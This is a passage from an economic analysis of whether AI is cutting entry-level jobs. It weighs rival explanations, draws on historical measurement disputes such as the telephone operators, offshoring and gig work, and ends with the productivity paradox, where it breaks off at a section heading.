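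That test can't fully separate the two causes, because interest rates were high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release. The most informative months, those in 2022 when rates were already rising but ChatGPT didn't yet exist, favor the interest-rate explanation. However, benefit claims mostly reflect what happens to experienced workers, for whom the ADP study also found no comparable gap.

Frank and colleagues have more relevant evidence from the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. Those who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. The decline therefore can't have started because AI was replacing work, though that may have prolonged it.

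The unchanged estimate in the ADP table is only weak evidence that interest rates didn't contribute to the gap. The control uses a measure of how employment in each occupation responded to interest rates before 2020, which mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods. Construction scores high and many office jobs score low, so jobs exposed to AI look less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker's analysis of government wage records provides a better estimate, that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline.

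### A market with little hiring and little firing

Since 2023, American employers have kept most of their staff but hired fewer people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Rodgers and Kassens estimate the effect on young workers in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share for 25- to 64-year-olds rose slightly. They compared these changes with five conditions that varied between states and over time. The fall in job openings mattered most, but growing demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of the decline in young people's employment rate.

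The 45% is based on adverts that ask for skills such as machine learning, which Rodgers and Kassens think make it harder for beginners to get hired. It doesn't measure how much work AI has replaced. If a bank stops advertising junior posts because a chatbot does the work, their method counts this as a fall in job openings, which they attribute to the business cycle. Some of AI's effect could therefore be counted as an effect of the business cycle.

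The model also fits recent graduates poorly. The share with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points, but the five estimated contributions add up to a fall of only 1.1 points. By the model's estimate, one of the five, the decline of manufacturing, raised graduates' employment by 2.2 points. It is hard to see why factory job losses would help graduates find work, so at least some of these contributions are probably just correlations.

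### Remote work

Working from home could reduce junior hiring because beginners learn from the people around them and are harder to supervise at a distance. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel and two coauthors (2026) studied hiring at a Fortune 500 company. The company hired fewer inexperienced people when its offices closed during the pandemic. After the offices reopened, it resumed hiring them but still preferred experienced people for teams spread across locations. Neither interest rates nor AI would easily explain this difference between teams at the same company.

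Nationally, Emanuel and coauthors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. That rise was small, with unemployment among graduates under 29 averaging 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025. The New York Fed (2026) reports a larger increase among graduates aged 22 to 27, from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. The age ranges differ and a single month is noisy, but much of the increase seems to have come after 2024, so the 64% estimate doesn't cover it.

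*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares remote work and AI directly, using data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Across 683 occupations, the scores for remote work and AI exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Software developers rank near the top on both and janitors near the bottom, so neither helps to separate the two causes. The comparison depends on jobs whose scores differ, such as bank tellers, who are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, and lawyers, who can work from home but are less exposed.

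When Lambert and Schindler tested remote work and AI exposure separately, both seemed important. Juniors' share of new hires fell by 1.7 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation higher on the remote-work score. For AI exposure, the figure was 1.3 points. When they tested both together, remote work still accounted for 1.4 points but AI exposure for only 0.4. Firms that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that hadn't. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on which firms actually used AI.

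In the ADP data, by contrast, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15, and the gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home. Even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. They suspect the difference in results comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by job title and work history, while the ADP comparison uses age, so a 40-year-old starting a second career could count as junior by the first measure but not the second. Nobody has yet established which difference between the studies explains it.

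The two causes may also work together. The Forked Lightning newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. If so, a firm might have gone remote in 2020, written down its procedures for remote staff and later given those procedures to an AI system. A test that includes both scores could then attribute to remote work some of the job losses that AI caused.

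### Education

Controlling for education halves the gap. One possible explanation is that the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, so employers hired fewer of them, and AI had nothing to do with it. Occupations that employ many graduates would then lose young workers, and those occupations are also exposed to AI. Education would be a confounder, a separate cause that makes AI look responsible, and controlling for it would be right.

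The other possibility is that AI does the work that people learn at university, such as drafting contracts or preparing accounts. Occupations with many graduates would then lose young workers because of AI, and the control would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the result can't show which is true.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the two ends of a range. The −0.09 estimate is also very uncertain. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates, so there are few occupations with similar education levels to compare. After the control, the data are consistent with anything from no gap to one as large as the original.

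In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. That difference is hard to attribute to graduates being worse prepared. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made less difference, so something else may also be affecting graduate jobs in general.

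### Errors in the exposure scores

Random errors in an exposure score make its effect look smaller. Some occupations get a high score by mistake, and because AI doesn't affect them much, they make the high-scoring group look healthier than it should. In the simplest case,

estimated effect = true effect × real variation / (real variation + random error)

where both kinds of variation are measured as variances. If half the variation in the score is random error, a true effect of −0.20 appears as −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10. Anyone who concluded from this that AI matters only a little would be wrong by half.

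When a test includes a second, related score, errors in the AI score also make the test attribute part of AI's effect to the second score. Suppose AI has a true effect of −0.20 and remote work has none. Suppose also that the remote-work score is accurate and has a correlation of 0.77 with true AI exposure. If half the variation in the AI score is random error, the test would on average estimate an effect of −0.06 for AI and −0.11 for remote work, so remote work would look like the more important cause.

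Lambert and Schindler checked for this by simulating data in which only AI mattered. They report that when the AI score contained as much random error as real variation, the results wrongly pointed to remote work in only 4.8% of 500 simulations. This suggests that such error rarely causes all of AI's effect to be attributed to remote work. But the figure presumably doesn't count cases in which only part of the effect is misattributed, and the calculation above suggests that these would be common.

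Exposure scores also differ in which work they count as exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each of them, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022. The choice of score mattered more for Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose unemployment results in the household survey changed direction with some scores.

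Lambert and Schindler used three AI scores to estimate how much of each was random error. If all three measured the same thing with independent errors, the estimated share of each score's variation that isn't error should fall between 0 and 1. It did only for the score by Eloundou and colleagues. The scores therefore probably measure different things, and averaging them might not give a better one. Systematic errors can also make an effect look too large. If raters overestimate AI's abilities in every desk job, the score partly measures desk work, and a slump in office hiring will look like an effect of AI.

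### The pandemic boom and what followed

Employment in the most and least exposed jobs was already following different paths before ChatGPT, which economists call a pre-trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. That fall reversed the pandemic gain and left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The table shows how much the size of the fall depends on the starting date.

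| Starting point | Position relative to 2018–2019 | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points | −30 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 | About −18 points |

Measuring the decline in exposed jobs from mid-2020 would mean blaming AI for the end of the pandemic boom. November 2022 is a fairer starting point, because by then these jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then. Instead it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates began to fall.

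This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show that something new began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The first 13 points of the decline took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month. The next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. On average, the decline didn't speed up after the release.

Employment can also keep falling for years after a single drop in hiring. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, and firms hire 250 people a year, all aged 22. If hiring drops to 200 a year and stays there, the group shrinks to 950 after one year, 900 after two, and 800 after four, when it stops shrinking. A lasting change in 2022, such as permanent remote work, could therefore produce a gap still growing in mid-2026. A temporary cause fits less well, because hiring should have recovered after the cause ended.

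The decline in 2022 and early 2023 began before ChatGPT, when AI tools were still weak, so AI replacing work is unlikely to explain much of it. AI is a more plausible cause of the continued low hiring since then, as the tools have improved and some of the other pressures have eased. The ADP declines are also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that interest rates and remote work wouldn't explain. However, the Danish study found no extra loss of young workers where employers encouraged chatbot use. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody yet knows whether it accounts for a small part or most of it.

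### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Some estimates compare employment with its own past trend instead of with other occupations. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, which former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, published one in November 2026. They estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

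The figure of 33.4 million jobs is a projection, made by extending a trend line about seven years beyond its last data point. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown by 210,000 fewer jobs a year than the line assumes, about 0.6% of white-collar employment, the whole shortfall disappears. Slower growth in the working-age population could explain some of the shortfall, as could higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring, both of which the researchers mention.

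The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline used for comparison with the current 31.9 million white-collar jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so measured from that month the shortfall is less than half as large. Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, or roughly 3.5%. If white-collar employment had grown at that rate, there would be about 1.8 million more white-collar jobs than there are now. These figures are all correct, but they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

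The 1.5 million is also close to the 1.4 million jobs that would be missing if the ADP gap applied to the whole country. That is a coincidence, since the first figure covers white-collar workers of all ages and the second covers only 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs.

The same researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been more willing than usual to hire beginners. But the boom reached other industries too, so comparing AI-using industries with the broader economy gives better evidence of a change specific to them than measuring the distance from a 2005–2019 trend.

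## How earlier job shifts were measured

Americans have argued over conflicting job figures before. It took about ten years to explain an apparent surge in gig work, and about ninety to find out what happened to telephone operators after dialing replaced them. Government data collected on offshoring in the 2000s never made clear how many jobs had gone abroad.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 4% of young, white, US-born working women were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, had just begun to install mechanical switches that let customers dial numbers themselves. By the end of 1930, nearly a third of American telephones had dials.

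The total number of operators gave no hint of a loss. According to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, the census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that tens of thousands of jobs had already disappeared. It calculated how many operators AT&T's companies would have needed in 1930 if each had still handled only as many calls as in 1921:

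213,400 needed − 143,979 employed = 69,421 missing jobs

Both figures can be right, because Americans were making far more calls. But the second is probably too high an estimate of the dial's effect. It includes every gain in efficiency since 1921, whatever the cause, and assumes people would have made just as many calls through a slower system.

The Bureau also studied individual exchanges, including one that converted nearly all its telephones in 1927.

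| Year | Experienced operators | Operators in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 |

Training almost stopped, and the number of experienced operators halved over four years, a fall of about 16% a year. At exchanges without dials, often as many as 40% of operators resigned in a year, so the company could have shrunk its experienced staff without dismissing anyone.

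Nobody at the time could say where the operators had gone, or what the girls who would have replaced them were doing instead. A federal committee complained in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931) that the official figures left out construction and many services. As a result, people could only roughly estimate how far growing industries had taken in workers whom others had shed.

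The Labor Department's Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities for a 1933 report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and about a third had done neither. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. But the sample was small, work was hard to find during the Great Depression, and the survey couldn't include anyone the company had never hired.

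Feigenbaum and Gross answered both questions with census records. They used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find the date each city got dial service, then compared 261 smaller cities that had it by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. The dates are exact because each city's changeover took only minutes.

Following operators from one census to the next was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their ancestors. They followed about 17% of the operators for ten years, and gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hardest to trace. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighborhood.

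Operators already in the job in cities that introduced dialing were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who did work, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change.

In the next generation, by contrast, the number of young operators dropped by 50% to 80% once a city had dial service, but the share of young women with a job barely moved. For every 100 young women at work, there were about 1.5 fewer operators, 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. Small gains in beauty parlors and office machine work made up the rest.

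This is good evidence that young women found other work, but it is imprecise. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, and the margin of error for the change in young women's employment rate is about 0.9 points, so the data can't quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman out of work. Feigenbaum and Gross also can't rule out a change in wages of up to 10% in either direction. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall.

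National totals understated the change for young women long after 1930. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by 16%. Census shares reported by Feigenbaum and Gross imply that the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell by about 61%, while the number of other operators rose by nearly half. AT&T's operator workforce peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, according to *Telephone Operators*, an article on ETHW, a history site for engineers. By then the company had been installing dial equipment for about thirty years.

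### Offshoring

In the early 2000s, people worried that American companies were moving office and factory work to lower-cost countries. Existing layoff figures contained little information about this, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) noted, so in 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added questions about it to its Mass Layoff Statistics.

The program's interviewers contacted an employer when at least 50 of its workers filed unemployment claims within five weeks and the layoff lasted more than 30 days. They asked whether the layoff included moving work to another site or another company, whether the new location was outside the United States, and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move.

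Employers attributed very few job losses in large layoffs to work moving abroad. *Layoffs Associated with "Movement of Work"* (Haver Analytics, 2004) gives the first results, for the first quarter of 2004. Of 239,361 workers in large layoffs, 16,021 lost their jobs because work moved, and 4,633 of them, or 1.9% of all the workers laid off, because it moved abroad. For all of 2006, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 13,367 workers who lost their jobs because work moved abroad. Most moves were within the country, usually from one part of a company to another, as Brown and Siegel (2005) also found in *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work*.

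These numbers undercount offshored jobs, mainly because of the size threshold. Suppose a company with 2,000 programmers lays off eight of them every week and gives their work to a team in India. At most 40 people file claims in any five weeks, so nobody interviews the company, even though it cuts 416 jobs in a year. Larger single layoffs could also go uncounted, because not everyone files. In the Californian test of six large employers described earlier, about 58% of laid-off workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. At that rate, a layoff of 85 people would produce 49 claims.

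The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged these gaps and warned that the figures also left out establishments with fewer than 50 workers, and companies that started or moved work elsewhere without laying anyone off. According to the bureau's handbook, budget cuts ended its separate collection of data on closures of worksites with 20 to 49 workers in the same year it began asking about offshoring.

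The threshold probably distorted both the kind and the amount of work that appeared in the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* reports that most of the workers whose work was moved had been in manufacturing, and that jobs leaving the country went mostly to Mexico and China. A factory closure can put hundreds of people out of work in a week, but an accounts department that sends its invoices abroad can shrink by one person at a time, and the program would have missed those losses.

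The other weakness was that the Bureau had to accept the employer's account. Companies had some reason to be frank because the Bureau kept their identities confidential, whereas employers that now name AI do so in public announcements. But companies also had to recognize what they had done as "moving work". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoffs Technical Note* defines this as reassigning activities that the company's own employees had performed at a worksite. A software firm that had its next product written in Bangalore from the start could truthfully answer that no work had moved, and so could a furniture maker that closed because its customers had switched to imports.

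The Bureau ended the whole program in 2013 to save money. The program's figures are decent evidence that offshoring did not cause many large layoffs. They can't show how many jobs went abroad, and a longer series with the same threshold could not have shown that either.

### Household and employer counts around 2000

The next dispute was about the total number of people at work. In the late 1990s, the employer payroll survey (CES) showed faster job growth than the household survey (CPS). After the 2001 recession, the CPS showed employment recovering while the CES showed it still falling.

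Part of the difference comes from definitions. According to FRED, the CPS counts farm workers, people who work in private homes and people on unpaid leave, and the CES doesn't. Statisticians can adjust the totals for this, but adjusted totals still don't show whether the two sources agree about any particular person, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In this invented example, a survey and a set of employers' records cover the same 1,000 people.

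| | Employer reports a job | No employer reports a job |
|---|---|---|
| Household reports a job | 600 | 50 |
| Household reports no job | 40 | 310 |

The survey counts 650 people as employed and the records count 640. The totals differ by less than 2%, but 90 people appear as employed in only one of the two sources.

In *Exploring Differences in Employment between Household and Establishment Data*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2013) linked people's answers in the Current Population Survey (CPS) to employers' reports on them. They found substantial disagreement about who had a job, even after allowing for differences in definition. They had expected disagreement to be most common among people with a weak attachment to work and in marginal or unusual jobs, and the people and jobs involved fitted that expectation.

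Surveys and payroll records can each miss jobs that the other counts, so neither is more reliable in every case. If a student works two Saturdays in a shop that reports her wages, but her father tells the interviewer that she doesn't have a job, only the records count it. If a café pays a dishwasher in cash and reports nothing, but he tells the interviewer that he is employed, only the survey counts his job.

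About ten years after economists began to puzzle over the totals, Abraham and colleagues first circulated their results in 2009. They explain where the two kinds of source are most likely to disagree, which is more useful than deciding which survey was right.

Casual work may also help explain why ADP's files and the American Community Survey nearly agree about young people in jobs such as accounting but not about those in cleaning and home care, where work is more often irregular. However, the two sources still disagreed when the comparison covered only full-time employees, so casual work can explain at most part of the disagreement.

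### Gig work

In 2015 the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger surveyed an online panel and found that about 16% of workers were freelancers, temps, on-call staff or contract workers, a group that includes gig workers such as Uber drivers. A special supplement to the government's Current Population Survey had put the share at about 11% in 2005. But when the government repeated that supplement in 2017, it found about 10%, and in 2019 Katz and Krueger concluded that the real increase had probably been modest.

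Tax returns seemed to support the surge. The share of the workforce reporting a profit from self-employment rose by about 20% after 2000, to just under 12% in 2014, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research. The regular labor force surveys showed no change, so some observers suspected that people were doing gig work without telling interviewers.

*New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2025) tested this with a second set of tax records, in which companies report what they pay contractors. If gig work had caused the increase, those payments should have explained it, but after 2005 they didn't. Most of the increase came from earnings that people with low incomes had reported themselves, in the range where reporting more income raises their Earned Income Tax Credit.

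For a parent of two in that range, each extra dollar of earnings adds 40 cents to the credit. If she reports $1,000 from babysitting, her credit rises by $400. She owes about $141 in social insurance taxes, which leaves her $259 better off. She may have babysat for years without declaring it, or never babysat at all. Either way, she appears in the tax data as a new self-employed worker, although the amount of work in the economy hasn't changed.

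But a larger credit could also persuade people to work more. To separate extra work from extra reporting, Garin and colleagues looked at differences in tax incentives that arise at the very end of the year, too late for people to change how much they had worked. For example, a child born on 31 December counts for the whole tax year, while one born on 1 January doesn't count until the next. Only people who gained from reporting more self-employment did so, and companies' reports of what they had paid didn't change. The effect grew over the years as more people learned about the credit.

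The 2022 version of *New gig work or changes in reporting?* attributed up to 59% of the growth in self-employment rates to changes in reporting. If the rate in the tax data rose by about two percentage points, reporting would explain up to 1.2 points, leaving at least 0.8 for real changes in work and anything else. It also found that reporting explained all of the tendency for self-employment to rise in bad times, so a researcher who trusted the raw tax data could have concluded that recessions push people into gig work.

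In a 2022 version of their paper, Garin and colleagues warned against preferring administrative data to surveys. By 2024, they had revised it to warn only against preferring self-reported tax data to other sources. The narrower warning is better supported, because the companies' reports showed no such bias. An employer's wage filing is also an administrative record, but employers receive no credit for listing employees who don't exist. If anything, they can save money by leaving people out or calling them contractors, since they owe unemployment insurance tax on the staff they report.

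### What carries over to AI

The early figures in these disputes were mostly accurate counts, but people misread them. They took the number of operators as a measure of how many jobs dial telephones had replaced, or the number of large layoffs as a measure of offshoring. A lack of AI layoffs could likewise be misread as a sign that AI isn't replacing work, especially since the largest drop in both the operators' exchange and the ADP files was in hiring.

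The cases also show that the results depend on who answers and why. A low-income parent filling in a tax return had a reason to report more work. A manager asked by the government about offshoring had to decide whether a gradual change counted. Collecting more answers of the same kind would have made the results look more precise without fixing either problem.

People's memories add another error to surveys of job loss. Every two years, the government asks CPS households whether anyone has lost a job because, for example, a plant closed or a position was eliminated. Until 1992 it asked about the previous five years, and since 1994 it has asked about the previous three. Successive three-year windows overlap by one year, so researchers can check people's memories by comparing the two surveys' counts for that year. Suppose the first survey finds 100 people who lost a job that year, and the second,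 with an equally large sample, finds 70. The number of jobs lost that year can't have changed, so apart from sampling error, about 30 people in the second sample must have forgotten the loss or stopped thinking of it as a job loss.

Dixon's poll about jobs lost to AI since 2023 covers an even longer period, and its 3% figure would be too low if respondents forgot job losses. Someone who found a better job within weeks is probably more likely to forget than someone who was out of work for a year, so such polls may also make the typical job loss look worse than it was.

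None of these cases closely matches AI. Offshored work still has a worker whom a statistician in another country could in principle count, but work taken over by AI leaves no such worker to count. The CPS study examined whether people had jobs, but not why they had lost them. The gig work dispute was about how people earned their money rather than whether a machine had replaced them, and the tax credit behind much of that dispute has no obvious counterpart in payroll data.

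The telephone operators are the closest parallel, because a machine took over a common entry-level job. But dial service replaced one well-defined task and reached each city on a known date. AI has no such date, since staff may use it for months before their firm officially adopts it. The young women who missed out on operator jobs could become typists and secretaries, jobs that dial service did not threaten. Today, many of the office jobs that a young customer service worker might turn to are also highly exposed to AI. The recovery that Feigenbaum and Gross found in the 1920s and 1930s is therefore weak evidence that the same would happen now.

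## The productivity paradox and its lessons on timing

AT&T took decades to replace most of its operators, and many economists expect AI's effects to arrive slowly too. They often quote the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in *The New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." If the effects of computers took years to appear in economic data, AI could also be changing work in ways that don't appear there yet.

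Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked. In the United States, it grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, fast enough to double in 21 years. Between 1979 and 1997 it grew by only 1.2% a year, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. At that rate, doubling takes 58 years. Yet businesses were buying computers throughout the later period. In a sample cited by The New York Review of Books, the share of businesses investing in them rose from about 40% in 1977 to more than 80% by the late 1990s.

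### Why computers seemed to make no difference

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that firms need time to reorganize around a new technology, using electric motors as his example. Rinehart (2026) retold the story in US Senate testimony in June. Before electricity, factories were laid out around a large central engine that drove every machine through belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This layout often required a new building. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

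The economist Zvi Griliches stressed in 1994 that statisticians can't measure some kinds of output well. More than three quarters of computer investment had gone into industries such as finance, trade and services, where a unit of output is hard to define. When banks installed cash machines, customers could withdraw money at midnight, but statisticians didn't count that as extra output. For some services, they even estimated output from the hours people worked, so measured productivity could not rise even if computers helped people produce more per hour.

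Computers may also have been too small a part of the economy to matter, as Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in the same year. A type of equipment adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of national income:

contribution to growth = share of income earned by computers × growth in the stock of computers

If computers account for 1% of national income and their number grows by 20% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews this explanation of the paradox and several others.

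One possible explanation is that computers were less useful than people believed. A lawyer with a word processor may redraft a contract ten times instead of twice, but the client ends up with much the same contract.

### What the late 1990s settled

Productivity growth then sped up, from about 1.5% a year in 1974–1994 to 2.8% in 1995–2004. In 2000 Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology. This fitted their earlier argument, because computers had by then become a much larger part of the economy.

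The acceleration also supported David's argument. Baslandze and colleagues cite research suggesting that the gains came in industries where firms reorganized production around the technology. In *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*, Gordon (2004) found that productivity grew considerably faster in 2000–2003 than in the boom of 1995–2000, although technology spending slumped after 2000. If computers had helped only as extra equipment, productivity growth should have slowed along with the spending. A delayed payoff from earlier investment would explain why it didn't. But firms were also cutting staff after the 2001 recession, which can raise output per hour for a while without any new technology.

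Data revisions showed that Griliches was partly right. In 1999 the US national accounts began to treat business software as an investment instead of a running cost, which raised measured output. But the revised figures still show slow growth before 1995, so mismeasurement explains only part of the puzzle.

The view that computers were overrated proved the least accurate, but it wasn't entirely wrong. The fast productivity growth lasted only about ten years, and Gordon had argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the past.

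### The J-curve

In 2017 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the same paradox in AI, which was improving quickly while productivity grew slowly. They argued that optimism about the technology's future and disappointment with recent growth could both be justified, especially while firms were restructuring. They later developed this into the productivity J-curve, named after a line that dips before it climbs.

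For example, suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth 10 units a year, and it moves 10 of them to redesigning how the firm works. Suppose also that the redesign is worth the 100 units they would otherwise have produced. It is an investment, like a new machine, but statisticians don't count it as output because the firm does it internally and doesn't sell it.

| Period | Goods produced | Value of the redesign | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
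|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 900 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| Afterwards | 1,150 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, although the firm is no less productive, and then jumps by 28%, when the true gain is 15%. Economists who try to separate gains in efficiency from gains due to more equipment will also overstate the efficiency gain in the last period. The accounts never recorded the redesign as an investment, so its whole return looks like efficiency that cost nothing.

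The error in growth rates depends on changes in hidden investment. A firm that always has 10% of its people redesigning work will look 10% less productive than it is, but its growth will look right. So the J-curve predicts that productivity will look worst while firms are rapidly increasing such work. After counting hidden investment connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that productivity in 2017, allowing for capital as well as labor, was about 16% higher than the official figure.

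### Missing output after 2004

Productivity growth slowed again after 2004, to about 1.3% a year over the next decade. Many people blamed measurement, since smartphones, maps and search engines gave users a lot for free. Syverson published a detailed case against that explanation in 2017, and in a 2018 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, described weak productivity as a worldwide problem.

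One argument against blaming the productivity slowdown on mismeasurement is the amount of output that would have to be missing from the data. Annual growth was 1.5 percentage points lower for eleven years, which left US output about 15% lower by 2015 than it would have been, a gap of roughly $3 trillion a year. Estimates of what free digital services were worth to their users fell far short of that. To account for the missing output, technology industries would have had to grow several times as fast as the data showed. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more information technology.

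Syverson also compared national income with output. If firms pay programmers to make free products, the programmers' wages count as income but the products don't count as output, so measured income should exceed measured output. It did, but the gap began before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

This argument is convincing, and its method is useful for AI too. Measurement was imperfect both before and after 2004, so it could explain the slowdown only if the error had grown by about 1.5 points a year. Anyone who says that AI's gains are large but uncounted should likewise be able to say roughly how large they are and in which industries.

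### A test of displacement

Productivity also provides a check on claims about jobs, because if AI replaces workers and output holds steady, output per hour rises by definition. Suppose 20 office workers each produce $100 an hour and 80 service workers each produce $50. Together they produce $6,000 an hour, or $60 per hour worked. AI then lets 19 office workers do the work of 20. If the displaced worker stays unemployed, the remaining 99 people still produce $6,000 an hour, or $60.61 per hour worked. If the displaced worker finds a service job, all 100 produce $6,050, or $60.50 per hour worked. Productivity rises by about 1% either way, so it can't show whether displaced people find other work.

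The newest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, and cover American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | +4.9% | 0.0% | +4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | +2.6% | +0.2% | +2.4% |
| Average per year since late 2019 | +2.7% | +0.4% | +2.3% |

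US worker productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. This looks like the effect of displacement, with more output from the same number of hours. According to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, the jump could explain why payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in that quarter. But an annual rate of 4.9% means a rise of about 1.2% in three months, and quarterly productivity is volatile. Over the whole year it grew by 2.4%, barely more than its average since 2019 and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Hours may also have grown slowly because few additional people were available to work.

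The annual figure is good evidence against mass replacement. If AI had replaced 10% of all hours worked since late 2022 without any loss of output, productivity would have risen by 11%, or about 3 points a year, which is more than it actually grew. Replacing even 5% would have added 1.4 points a year, leaving less than 1 point for everything else that normally makes workers more productive. Productivity grew by 1.5% a year even in the weak period from 2007 to 2019.

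A job loss the size of the ADP gap would not be visible in productivity data. If it applied to the whole country, it would equal about 0.9% of employment over three and a half years and raise productivity growth by at most about 0.25 points a year. Routine revisions to productivity growth are as large. For example, in November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put annual growth 0.3 points below the December figure.

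An earlier revision, in March, lowered the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. With that revision and a new quarter of data, the estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains from AI were not yet visible in national data, but the revision led him to see signs of them. The revision means that fewer hours produced the same output, but measured productivity would have risen by the same amount whether AI or something else had made those hours unnecessary.

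### What else could have raised productivity

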